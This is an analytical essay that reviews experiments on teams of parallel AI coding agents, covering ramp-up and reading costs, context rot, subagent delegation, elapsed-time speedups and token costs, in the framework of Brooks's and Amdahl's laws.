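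Mixing different models may help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Mixing also gives up part of the appeal of copying, because a company that wants variety has to use some models that are not its best. On the contest problems, groups of five from one model gained less from voting than mixed groups but were more reliable, at 0.94 against 0.91, probably because the stronger models supplied more of the single-model groups.

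### Where the two cases part

Both sides can agree that some work is sequential and that copies need some information about a project before they are useful. They disagree about how much work is sequential and how much information the copies need. Experiments and real projects can help to answer the four questions behind this disagreement.

- **Ramp-up:** Is a new copy productive almost at once, or does it need so much information about the project that the time saved on training comes back as reading and briefing?
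- **Divisibility:** How much of a large program can agents build at the same time, and how much has to wait for shared design decisions?
- **Combining changes:** Can agents reconcile their work cheaply, or does the cost grow faster than the team?
- **Review:** Can copies check each other well enough to keep up with what they write, or does the work queue for a few trusted reviewers?

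## Whether a new copy needs bringing up to speed

Unlike Brooks's newcomers, a new copy of a coding model doesn't have to learn the technology. It can already write the programming language, use the common libraries and run the usual tools. If the project is a popular open-source one, the model may have been trained on its code. But the copy starts with no information about a private codebase, the reasons for its odd parts, or a decision that another agent made an hour ago.

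Human newcomers lack the same knowledge, but they have to learn it only once, and after a few months they can explain it to the next hire. A copy keeps what it learns only while its conversation lasts, so ramp-up has to be repeated in every conversation, and the thousandth copy on a project starts out knowing as little as the first. How much this matters depends on how much each copy has to read and how long it then works.

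### Reading the code afresh

The simplest approach is to let each copy search the codebase and open files itself. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, it spent 76% of its tokens searching and reading files, and about 12% each on running programs and editing. The 76% figure overstates ramp-up, because even an engineer with ten years on the project would reread a function before changing it.

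*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing in much larger programs. Its 100 tasks come from 29 systems, such as CPython and Kubernetes, that average 2.4 million lines of code. Each task gives the agent a written proposal for a change, and the agent has to work out which parts of the system to modify. Across 28 combinations of model and agent tool, agents used 60% of their turns to find the relevant code while writing a first solution, and 44% while repairing it. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, took 58 minutes per task on average. If it divided its time the way the average agent divided its turns, it spent roughly half an hour finding code. That is much shorter than the month of training in Brooks's example, but the next copy has to repeat the search.

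The agents also stopped looking too early. Depending on the agent, they opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the human developers had changed. They failed most often because they changed some of the right modules and missed others. When Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of files and interfaces taken from the developers' solution, Opus 5 went from solving 14% of the tasks to 34%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 3% to 25%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 1% to 17%. The number of turns changed little for the first two and rose for the third, so the missing information had mainly made their work less correct rather than slower. The list included design decisions as well as facts about the code, and no planner would have it in advance, so an ordinary briefing would probably help less.

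Orientation can also take very few tokens. When a bug report names the function at fault, a plain text search is nearly enough. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found the right files using about 920 tokens, although the test covered only six issues in one small library. *CrossSWE* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 start editing early, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash explore for longer without consistently doing better.

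A team can also have a cheaper model explore the repository. Al Awad (2026), in *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization*, found that cheaper explorers used 84–95% fewer tokens than the best one and were 78–94% as successful at putting a relevant file among their first three guesses.

### When the reading matters

Suppose a job needs W tokens of work that agents can divide evenly, and each agent must first read R tokens to find its way. If every token takes the same time, one agent needs R + W and each of N agents needs R + W/N. The speedup is

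S(N) = (R + W) / (R + W/N).

This is Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of R/(R + W). The agents read at the same time, but each must do its own reading, so the reading limits the team just as sequential work would. Speedup cannot exceed 1 + W/R.

The table uses invented but plausible numbers, with 50,000 tokens of reading per agent and 5 million tokens of work.

| Agents | Share of each agent's tokens spent on orientation | Speedup | Total tokens, compared with one agent |
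|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 92 | 10.9 |

Orientation adds little to the total work of ten agents. A thousand agents, however, use more than five times as many tokens as a hundred and are less than twice as fast. For a job of 500,000 tokens, the maximum speedup falls from 101 times to 11 times, and ten agents already spend half their tokens on orientation. Orientation is therefore a small part of the work for an agent that spends a day building its own module, but most of the work for one that joins a huge codebase to fix one line.

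In this calculation an extra copy never delays the job, so Brooks's law in the strict sense does not apply. It does apply if one planner has to brief every worker. Suppose the planner writes 500 tokens for each brief. The team's total time is then R + W/N + 500N, which is lowest at 100 agents, with a speedup of about 34. With 1,000 agents the speedup is 9, no better than with ten. Real models write much more slowly than they read, so briefing would take a larger share of the time than it does here, and reading a smaller one.

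A tree of planners avoids most of this delay. If every planner briefs ten agents, three rounds of briefing reach 1,000 workers, and the sequential part shrinks from 500,000 tokens to 15,000. Cursor organises its large teams of agents this way. It also argues that the tree saves memory, since a lone agent has to keep the overall goal in its context along with the details it is working on. But each planner has to decide what to leave out of the brief, so a worker at the bottom may get the plan third-hand.

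### Instruction and progress files

Teams can write down what every newcomer should know in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding tools automatically put into each new agent's context. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory that holds a project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions, so developers don't have to explain them in every session. A long file fills the context window with things the agent may not need. Several tools therefore load a folder's instructions only when the agent opens something inside it, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents.

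Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They ran four agents using 2025 models on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents worked with no file, with an AI-written file or, in the lesser-known projects, with the developers' own file.

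AI-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be chance. The AI-written files raised the cost by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Most of the files contained an overview of the codebase, but they did not help agents reach a relevant file in fewer steps. The agents followed the files' instructions, using the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which accounts for much of the extra cost.

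*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) classes both this experiment and a later one, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), as null or conflicting results. As an example of how the files become outdated, it cites a README for a library of agent skills that stated three different totals. A stale line like that would mislead every copy that loads it.

This seems to contradict the experience of Anderson and colleagues, whose agent deployed its software much faster once it had a document about past failures. Their document probably helped because it contained lessons no agent could have found by reading the code, while an overview repeats what a few searches would show. Gloaguen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and advise developers to include only what the repository doesn't already explain.

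The experiment also leaves out the case that matters most for a team, where an agent needs to know what its colleagues recently decided. Each agent worked alone from a detailed task description, so there were no colleagues' decisions to record. Parallel agents need a progress file that records such decisions. This file should be more valuable than an overview, but it also takes more effort to keep current, because every agent that changes the plan has to update it and every other agent has to read it again.

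### Starting from another agent's conversation

A copy can skip the reading by inheriting the conversation of an agent that has already done it. To process a text, a model computes a set of internal numbers for each token, and the company running the model can store them. If a second request begins with exactly the same text, the model loads the stored numbers instead of computing them again, so inheriting a conversation can take much less computation than processing it from scratch.

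*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) lists what providers charge for new and cached input. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.40 per million tokens read from the cache. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5.00 and $0.50, plus $6.25 per million tokens to store the text in the cache.

At the GPT-5.6 Sol prices, a worker that inherits 100,000 tokens pays 4 cents for them instead of 40. But the model rereads the whole conversation on every turn, so the worker pays those 4 cents each time. Over 100 turns the inherited text costs $4.00, while a 10,000-token brief would cost about 44 cents. This rereading is also why token totals for coding sessions are so large. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one coding model, or about 52,000 tokens a turn.

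Of the methods in use today, inheriting a conversation comes closest to Patel's idea that copies could share their internal states. The new copy gets its predecessor's exact state instead of a summary. But information passes only from the old copy to the new one, because an ordinary cache can't combine what two copies learn after they separate. The new copy also inherits its predecessor's false starts and mistaken assumptions.

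### Long conversations and fresh ones

Context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its conversation grows, keeps a team from running the same agents indefinitely to avoid repeating most ramp-up. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 that answered hard questions by searching through documents. The models had context windows of at least 200,000 tokens, but they often gave up, or gave an answer they said they were unsure of, long before the window was full.

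On one benchmark, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way. Telling the model to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%. The failures became more common as unsuccessful attempts piled up in the conversation, and they happened even on questions the model usually got right.

Shortening the history helped. The researchers tried summarising it, deleting old search results, and sending subagents to do parts of the search and report back. Subagents worked best for Qwen3.5, raising its average accuracy from 54% to 65%. A summary worked best for GLM-4.7, raising its average from 52% to 60%. Part of the gain came from extra searching, since the models searched two or three times as much on the hardest benchmark once their history was shorter.

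*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about agents that make business decisions over 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the researchers left the conversation intact, and by about half when they shortened it. Padding the conversation with extra text lowered success but did not make the decline steeper. The paper concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, not the length of the text.

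The two results may be compatible. In a search, most of the history is failed attempts that the agent can do without, while in a chain of decisions each step may need a result from an earlier one. Software work involves both. A fresh copy is well placed to try another fix for a bug after three have failed, but it cannot shorten a chain of changes that build on each other.

Neither study tested coding or showed how much help better tools can give. Agents already keep material out of their context by writing it to files. In Anthropic's project to build a C compiler, for example, the test program logged details to a file and printed only a few lines. But files don't fully replace a larger context window. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same tasks and working files with a window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after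 two hours, and still 4.4 points higher after twelve.

The timing of summaries is also crude. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, today's agents summarise when the context window is nearly full or at fixed intervals, regardless of what they are doing. An agent that summarises in the middle of a delicate change becomes something like a newcomer to its own work.

### Splitting the reading among several agents

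A team can also divide the reading, so that no agent has to hold the whole codebase. Samway and colleagues, including Nouha Dziri of Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, studied whether this avoids the context limit. ODSC's post about the research, *Scaling Inference Compute with Coding Agent Teams*, describes a single agent whose context window fills with files, test runs and log lines until its attention degrades.

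They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, agents get a program they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and have to write a program that behaves the same way. A lead agent could hand parts of the job to workers, and each worker saw only its own assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role and was told to use workers throughout. The teams scored about 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for one agent, and cost six to seven times as much.

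Most of the benefit came from exploration. When the workers only studied the program and reported back, and the lead wrote and checked all the code, the team scored the same 0.63 at about half the cost. Cheap workers were good enough for exploring. Going from 2 to 16 explorers running the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna increased the text in their reports from 17,000 to 75,000 characters and raised the score by 2.2 points.

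Adding more than four workers who wrote code did not help. As their number rose from 2 to 16, the average assignment shrank from 1,400 characters to 400, so each worker started with less of a briefing. The workers did little to make up for this, and each ran the original program only about once.

So agents can share the work of finding things out when the findings fit into short reports that one agent can read. The study doesn't show that a team can overcome the context limit, because these tasks never reached it. A lone agent finished in about two and a half minutes, with 22 tool calls. Sixteen reports totalling 75,000 characters come to perhaps 20,000 tokens, and Samway and colleagues note that the lead "can still hold the full picture". A codebase whose reports would overflow the lead's context window is a harder case. The result also depends on the task. On Commit0, a small benchmark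 that supplies the program's layout, there was less to discover, and workers were most useful for writing code.

The study also suggests that starting a new worker may cost more than resuming an old one. The lead could resume an existing worker, with its memory intact, or start a new one. Under full instructions, it resumed an old worker in 38–48% of assignments. When the researchers raised the limit from 5 workers to 20, the lead started two or three more new workers per task, mostly in place of resuming old ones. Scores changed by at most 1.6 points in either direction, while the cost rose by 5–17% in seven of ten settings. The extra reading is a plausible reason for the added cost, though the study did not isolate its effect.

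### Shared memory and messages

Copies can pool what they learn while they work by writing to a shared store or messaging each other. In principle this saves the most, because once one agent discovers something, the others don't have to. Samway and colleagues gave every agent a messaging tool and found no gain. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same with or without it, and teams made up entirely of Luna lost 4 to 7 points. About half of the messages from Luna workers failed because the workers named a recipient that didn't exist or filled in the wrong field.

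The stronger agents used messaging competently, but mostly to send the lead news it would soon get anyway. Workers sent each other fewer than one message per task, and telling them to treat each other as collaborators raised this only to about one. The most common question to the lead was where to find the original program after a worker had overwritten it. A line in a shared file could supply this kind of project knowledge.

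The test is weak evidence about larger teams, where a worker may well need to know what another has found. Samway and colleagues expect agents to share discoveries directly once a project outgrows what one agent can track, and they leave open whether this will come with stronger models or need special training. In a large team, a shared store also brings back the problem of reading what everyone else writes. If each of 1,000 agents adds one 200-token note, reading them all takes 200,000 tokens, four times as many as orientation took in the earlier example. The agents therefore need to search the store for relevant notes, which requires knowing what to look for.

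### Putting experience into the weights

The remaining option is for a company to train its model further on its own codebase, design documents and past reviews, so that every copy starts out with that knowledge. This works better for conventions and architecture, which change slowly, than for the plan of work, which would soon be out of date. Every update also makes the stored computation from earlier conversations useless, because it depends on the old weights.

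Companies routinely merge the experience of many copies when they train models. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model attempt many tasks in parallel, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the shared weights makes the successful behaviour more likely in every copy. Patel proposes that copies learn from each other this way while they do real work. That is harder, because a software team usually does each task once, and nobody may know for weeks whether a design decision was good. Much of what a worker learns in an afternoon also consists of single facts, such as which service rounds prices down, and writing one fact into the weights without disturbing others is harder than adding a line to a file.

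The agents in the studies above all ran on fixed weights and passed on what they learned as text. Merging experience into the weights so that a team can share knowledge during a project is still a proposal. If it became fast and cheap, each copy would need to read only what had changed since the last update. In the earlier example, cutting that reading from 50,000 tokens to 5,000 would raise the maximum speedup from 101 to 1,001.

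## What adding agents does to time, quality and cost in controlled tests

Ramp-up and work that agents cannot divide both limit what a team can gain. Researchers can measure the actual gain only by running teams and lone agents on the same job. Four groups have published such tests since December 2025, but they did not all measure the same thing.

Brooks's law is about when a job finishes, so a test of it has to measure elapsed time. Many published results instead compare the quality of work from a team and a lone agent given the same budget. A team can lose that comparison and still escape Brooks's law. If ten agents finish a job in a fifth of the time one agent would take, they use twice the tokens, which suits a manager with a deadline but not one with a tight budget.

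### Elapsed time when someone else divides the work

A Princeton-led group (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) ran the most direct test in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They gave teams of one to five copies of the same model a job of twenty subtasks. Each subtask was one Python function in its own file, with an exact description and ready-made tests. They used three such jobs (a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program that draws vector graphics) and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). They ran each combination five times and timed each run from start to finish.

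They also varied how much of the job had to be done in order. In the highly parallel version, agents could write 18 of the 20 functions in any order. In the mixed version, ten functions formed a chain in which each one called the one before it, and in the highly serial version the chain had sixteen. The researchers assigned these versions parallel shares of 90%, 50% and 20%, for which Amdahl's law limits five agents to speedups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times.

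In one experiment, a program divided the subtasks among the agents before they started and gave each chain of subtasks to a single agent. The median speedup was 1.36 overall. Highly parallel jobs gained the most, averaging 2.19, and highly serial ones gained almost nothing. On the parallel jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit set by Amdahl's law, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly below it.

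The ordering is unsurprising, because the researchers built the chains into the jobs. It is more informative that one model came close to the limit, because this shows that a handful of copies can work side by side with little loss when someone else has already divided the work correctly. The agents in this experiment didn't have to divide the work themselves, though, and that is often the hard part of a real project.

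### Elapsed time when the agents organise themselves

Mieczkowski and colleagues then repeated the jobs but let the agents divide the work themselves. The agents claimed subtasks from a shared list and sent each other messages. The median speedup fell to 0.88, so the typical self-organised run took longer than one agent working alone. This is a slowdown in the strict sense of Brooks's law, and it occurred with no more than five agents.

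Self-organised teams also had more test failures while work was in progress, with a median of 19 against 4 for teams with assigned work. Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or tried to write a function before the ones it depended on existed. In one run, all three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found that pairs of agents can have trouble even with tasks that either could finish alone.

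Agents spent much of their effort communicating. Larger teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent replied without completing anything. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash on a mixed job, 45% of the replies achieved nothing. Many came from an agent that had finished its own work and was congratulating the one still busy. In another run, a Claude agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked.

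Self-organisation had one advantage, which was less waiting for slow agents within each round. The agents worked in rounds that lasted until the slowest reply arrived. That reply typically came 2.64 seconds later than the average one with assigned work, but 1.42 seconds later in self-organised teams, where a free agent could pick up work that a slow one had not started. The time saved was too small to make up for self-organisation's disadvantages.

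This is good evidence that badly organised copies can slow each other down, but it may exaggerate how much. The functions were so short that agreeing on who would write one could take as long as writing it, and agents in a real product do not have to wait for each other after every reply. Other features of the experiment make the self-organised teams look better than they were. The researchers reran runs that never finished up to twice and left out those that still failed. This happened 91 times, always in self-organised teams, and 60 of them were with GPT-5.2. The agents also reported their own subtasks as done, and nobody independently checked that the work passed its tests.

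### Elapsed time on whole programs

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) of the University of Illinois tested agents on building complete programs, a much larger job than writing twenty short functions. They used OpenAI's Codex and compared an agent working alone with one that could start up to 20 subagents at once. The main agent decided whether to use subagents and how to split the work. It always used them, typically starting between 7 and 10.

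The tasks came from two benchmarks, with 30 drawn at random from each. ProgramBench, which Samway and colleagues also used, lets agents run the original program, while NL2Repo supplies only a written description of a Python library. Both score the finished code by the share of tests it passes, and the tests are hidden from the agents. Lyu and colleagues saved or reconstructed each run's code at five-minute intervals and scored every version, so they could compare a lone agent with a team at the same point in their runs.

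On NL2Repo the team was faster. It passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, against 17% for the lone agent, and 70% after twenty minutes, against 65%. By then it had exceeded the lone agent's final score of 68%, which took 27 minutes on average. The team had no such lead on ProgramBench, where both scored zero after five minutes and about 69% after twenty.

NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so a module that a subagent finishes early earns points early. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent writes the file that connects the modules. The main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes when it had subagents and 9.0 minutes when it worked alone, so delegation delayed integration, which is a serial step. ProgramBench is the closer match for a customer waiting for a working program.

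The table shows how the runs ended when each agent stopped by its own choice.

| Benchmark and model | Score alone (%) | Score with subagents (%) | Minutes alone | Minutes with subagents | Cost with subagents, compared with alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 26.6 | 19.3 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 3.1 times |
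| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 60.8 | 52.4 | 2.6 times |

On ProgramBench, several helpers made the job a little slower with one model, clearly slower with another and somewhat faster with the third. These times are only a rough test of Brooks's law, because an agent stops when it judges the work finished, so a team that takes longer may be working more slowly or more thoroughly.

### Longer jobs, and agents that arrive late

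Lyu and colleagues tested agents on three hard ProgramBench tasks: a viewer for differences between files (delta), a tool that shrinks web style sheets (lightningcss) and a compiler for the Solidity language (solar). To prevent early stopping, whenever an agent stopped, it received a message to continue, until a fixed time limit. The lone agent had up to 20 hours. The team usually had 4 hours and was told to use its subagents aggressively.

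Once their programs compiled, the teams generally scored higher than the lone agents after the same amount of time. On lightningcss with GPT-5.6 Sol, the team finished in 4 hours and scored 0.6 points higher than the lone agent, which ran for 18.2 hours. The ratio of these run times, about 4.5, overstates the speedup, because the lone agent's score rose only slowly late in its run and had probably reached nearly the same level much earlier.

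A smaller set of runs with Claude Opus 5.5 gives a cleaner estimate of the speedup. In six pairs of runs on delta and solar, the team had two hours and the lone agent had four. The team was ahead at two hours in every pair, but after four hours the lone agent had, on average, roughly matched the team's final result, which implies a speedup of about two. Opus 5.5 started between 4 and 13 subagents when it worked on these programs without a time limit to fill, so the speedup was probably well below the number of agents. These runs suggest that adding copies avoids the slowdown Brooks described but still brings diminishing returns.

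Brooks's law is about workers who join a job already under way, but almost every test starts all of its agents together. One part of the Illinois study comes closer, and it found that adding agents late did not delay the work. Lyu and colleagues took the code that a lone agent had written after 8 to 12 hours, when its progress had slowed, and gave it to a new main agent that could start subagents. With both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the new team raised the score within three hours, sooner than new agents working alone did.

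The case differs from Brooks's example because the team replaced the original worker instead of joining that worker. Nobody had to stop work to train the newcomers, who read the code and notes the previous agent had left. Late arrivals still did harm in one takeover of delta, where the code passed 747 tests after two and a half hours but the final version did not compile and scored zero.

### What the extra agents cost

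Lyu and colleagues found that a lone agent matched or beat a team at equal cost on randomly drawn tasks. For $3, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 67% on NL2Repo and 68% on ProgramBench. For the same amount, the team scored 32% and zero, because it had spent the money on modules that did not yet form a working program. The team took the lead only after spending about four times a lone agent's average cost.

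The final gain of 1 to 5 points is small next to the variation between runs. Two runs of the same ProgramBench task with the same GPT-5.6 Sol setup differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, subagents helped in one repetition and hurt in the other. The largest gain was 4.7 points, with GPT-6.1 Sol, but more than half of it came from a single task that the lone agent failed badly. The median gain for that model was 1.5 points. Still, the average gain was positive for all three models, so it is probably real.

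A team with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main agent and the much less expensive GPT-5.6 Luna as its subagents scored about 2 points lower than the lone agent on both benchmarks and cost more. Samway and colleagues had found that cheap subagents were good enough to explore a program and report back, but they seem to be less useful for helping to build one.

In the Princeton experiment, the number of tokens needed for a given speedup depended heavily on how serial the job was. Across all runs with assigned work, the increase in tokens only slightly exceeded the speedup. On highly serial jobs, however, assigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent for an average speedup of 1.13. Most of the agents had no work to do, yet they kept reading the task list and replying. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but the speedup did not.

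Cost determines how many agents a company would choose to add, but not whether adding them delays a job. Doubling the speed at three times the cost is attractive when an engineer is waiting, but less so when the same computing power could run two other jobs.

### Where the extra points came from

Subagents helped most on hard programs, and Lyu and colleagues investigated why on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks. A lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 56%, and subagents added 8.8 points. Subagents added 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 74% alone. The researchers conclude that parallel agents help less as single agents improve.

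The trend is less certain than those three averages suggest. The median gains on the same 16 tasks were 4.9, 6.7 and 3.1 points, which is not a steady fall. On the ten of those tasks that were also in the random sample, the median gain rose with each model, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. With one to three runs per task and so much variation between runs, these data are not enough to tell which pattern will continue.

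Lyu and colleagues' explanation for the shrinking gain is more convincing than the trend itself. They read 17 runs by lone GPT-5.6 Sol agents on seven of the hard tasks, and every time the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On a database tool called skeema, the agent stopped even though its tests had never connected to a database. Teams compared their program with the original more often, so they caught more mistakes.

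To test whether the improvement came from the checking or the extra agents, the researchers added a short instruction to the lone agent's prompt, telling it to try every command and option of the original program first, record the results, and check each of them before finishing. The instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while subagents raised it by 8.8 points and cost 275% more. On atlas, a tool for managing database structures, the lone agent went from 47% to 75% with the instruction, and the team reached 77%. The median improvement from the instruction was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks such as atlas account for much of the average gain.

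The same instruction did almost nothing for the newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for 67 minutes on its own before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and passed 88% of the tests on atlas without help. In the older model, part of the apparent benefit of adding agents came from extra checking, which a manager could get without adding agents.

The long runs, in which no agent could stop early, suggested two further benefits, the first of which is a fresh context. Lyu and colleagues compared a lone agent that kept one conversation going for hours with a series of lone agents that each started with an empty conversation and worked on the same code for three hours. The fresh agents progressed faster over the first hour in all six comparisons. Final scores were close in five of them, but on delta with GPT-6.1 Sol the fresh agents ended clearly higher. In that comparison, the long-running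 agent had spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only item left in its notes, and six hours later it passed exactly the same tests as before.

A new team that started from the same code gained points sooner than the series of fresh lone agents. But the team cost 1.3 to 2.2 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 to 5 times as much with GPT-6.1 Sol, and it had no lead at equal cost. Context rot is therefore a stronger reason to replace a lone agent now and then than to run many agents together.

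The other benefit is that teams divide their code more finely. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, the lone agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. The team wrote 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code, and finished 16 points higher. It spent $1,201 to the lone agent's $260, but it was also ahead at equal cost. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether the division into files caused the lead. Telling a lone agent to split its work into modules and test each one accounted for at most a quarter of the team's advantage after four hours. Newer models also divide their code more finely without help. In the long runs, a lone GPT-6.1 Sol typically used 21 files where GPT-5.6 Sol had used one.

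### When dividing the program made it worse

On solar, the GPT-5.6 Sol team divided the program and ended 20 points below the lone agent. It was also behind at equal cost. About a third of the tests that the lone agent passed and the team failed were lost because the main agent had added a rule that rejects quoted text followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file ends that way, so the compiler stopped accepting valid programs. The main agent then ran 27 checks, and all of them passed, but they used only one-line programs.

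Most of the remaining difference came from tests the team had never passed, and two repeat runs also ended below the lone agent for that reason. With Claude Opus 5.5, the team did better than the lone agent. The team scored 92% on solar after four hours, while the lone agent scored 81% after eight, but the team cost 1.6 times as much. Whether a compiler like this suits a team therefore depends on the model as well as the program.

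Lone agents made mistakes of the same kind. Among the breakages the researchers could explain, edits to code that every input passes through caused 15 of 27 in lone-agent runs and 15 of 22 in team runs. But teams broke their programs more often and more severely, and only teams finished with a program that did not compile, which happened in 2 of 30 long runs.

An extra experiment, in which agents built an interpreter for the Lua language, shows how necessary work between modules can be left unassigned. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of Lua's nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Two of the libraries needed to read the core's record of which functions were currently running, but no agent was assigned to provide that access. This explains 69 of the 76 tests that the lone agent passed and the team failed. The researchers ran the experiment only once with a lone agent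 and once with a team, but human teams often make the same mistake when a task falls between two people's responsibilities.

### Where returns turned down

Two other studies report a team size beyond which adding agents stops helping. Neither measured elapsed time at different team sizes, so their turning points are not the one Brooks's law is about.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a lone agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents never talk and a program combines their answers. In a centralised team, one agent directs the others, and in a decentralised team, they debate as equals. A hybrid team combines direction and debate. The researchers tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families. After later additions, the results cover 260 combinations of model, organisation and benchmark.

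On average, teams made almost no difference, but their effect depended heavily on the task. On questions about company finances, where agents could study news, official filings and operations separately, a centralised team scored 81% higher than a lone agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored lower than a lone agent, by 39% to 70%. On SWE-bench Verified, a lone agent solved 52% of the software issues and the teams solved 44% to 51%.

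The software result is weak evidence because each combination covered only 20 issues and the uncertainty on each score was about 20 points either way. The researchers' most reliable finding is that teams gained little once a lone agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This agrees with the smaller gains Lyu and colleagues reported for newer models, though the models here date from 2025.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine for two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a centralised team gained less and less from each agent added beyond five. The researchers argue, based on how the number of turns grows, that each agent can do too little work when there are more than three or four.

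This limit follows largely from the design of the experiment. Every team had the same total budget as the lone agent, so each added agent left less for the others. A company that adds copies normally adds computing power too. The study's closest measure of time is its count of turns. Three debating agents took 26.1 turns in total, or nearly 9 each, while a lone agent took 7.2. If all turns were equally long, the debaters would have been slower even if they ran fully in parallel, but their turns were probably shorter because they spread the same number of tokens over more turns.

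Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested ten team sizes, from 1 to 32 agents. Each team used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot to build eight small web applications, including an online shop and a birthday reminder. They found that the best size was about eight agents for seven of the applications and six for the other, a film-ticket booking system.

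"Best" here means the fewest tokens per agent, which is an odd thing to minimise. Suppose that eight agents use 1,000 tokens each and sixteen use 1,100 each. Eight is better by this measure, even if sixteen would finish sooner or build a better shop. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so one agent would cost the least. The study reports neither time nor quality for the different team sizes, so despite its title it cannot show where adding agents starts to delay a project.

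Wu and colleagues did record time in a separate comparison between Claude Code and a team they modelled on Brooks's proposed "surgical team", with a coordinator and several specialists. Across five web applications, the team completed 86% of the required features and Claude Code 82%, with almost the same number of tokens. The team took 215 seconds on average and Claude Code 160, but one application accounts for most of that difference. On the other four, the team was about 6% slower. One agent could write each of these programs, which were several hundred lines long, in about two minutes, so there was little for a team to speed up.

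### From twenty agents to several hundred

The largest teams in these tests had 32 agents, and the ones timed against a lone agent had at most about 20. We can learn very little from teams this small about coordination overhead that grows with the square of team size. In Gunther's formula with a serial fraction of 0.05, five agents reach a speedup of 4.17 with no coordination overhead and 4.10 if β is 0.001. No experiment described here could detect that 2% difference, but with 1,000 agents the same β turns a speedup of nearly 20 into a slight slowdown.

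Even twenty agents would reach a speedup of 10.3 in one case and 8.6 in the other. To detect that gap, researchers would need a job that keeps twenty agents busy, and they would have to time many runs of it at each team size. The Illinois study came closest, but its main agent chose how many subagents to start, so the study did not measure how speed changes as the number of subagents rises.

The jobs were also mostly programs written from scratch, except for the software issues that Kim and colleagues used. Mieczkowski and colleagues told their agents exactly which function depended on which. On solar and Lua, the teams failed at connections that nobody had pointed out to them. A team working on a ten-year-old codebase would have more to read and would face far more of these undocumented connections.

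Other differences could help the larger team. An old codebase is already divided into modules, so agents do not have to wait for somebody to design them, and hundreds of small repairs in different places may need little coordination. The benchmark jobs were also short. A lone agent built most of the random programs in under an hour, so dividing the work and combining the results took a large part of the total time. On a job that would take one agent a year, those steps might take a much smaller share of the time, and a team could gain more from its size than in any of these experiments.

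## Whether parallel agents can combine their changes

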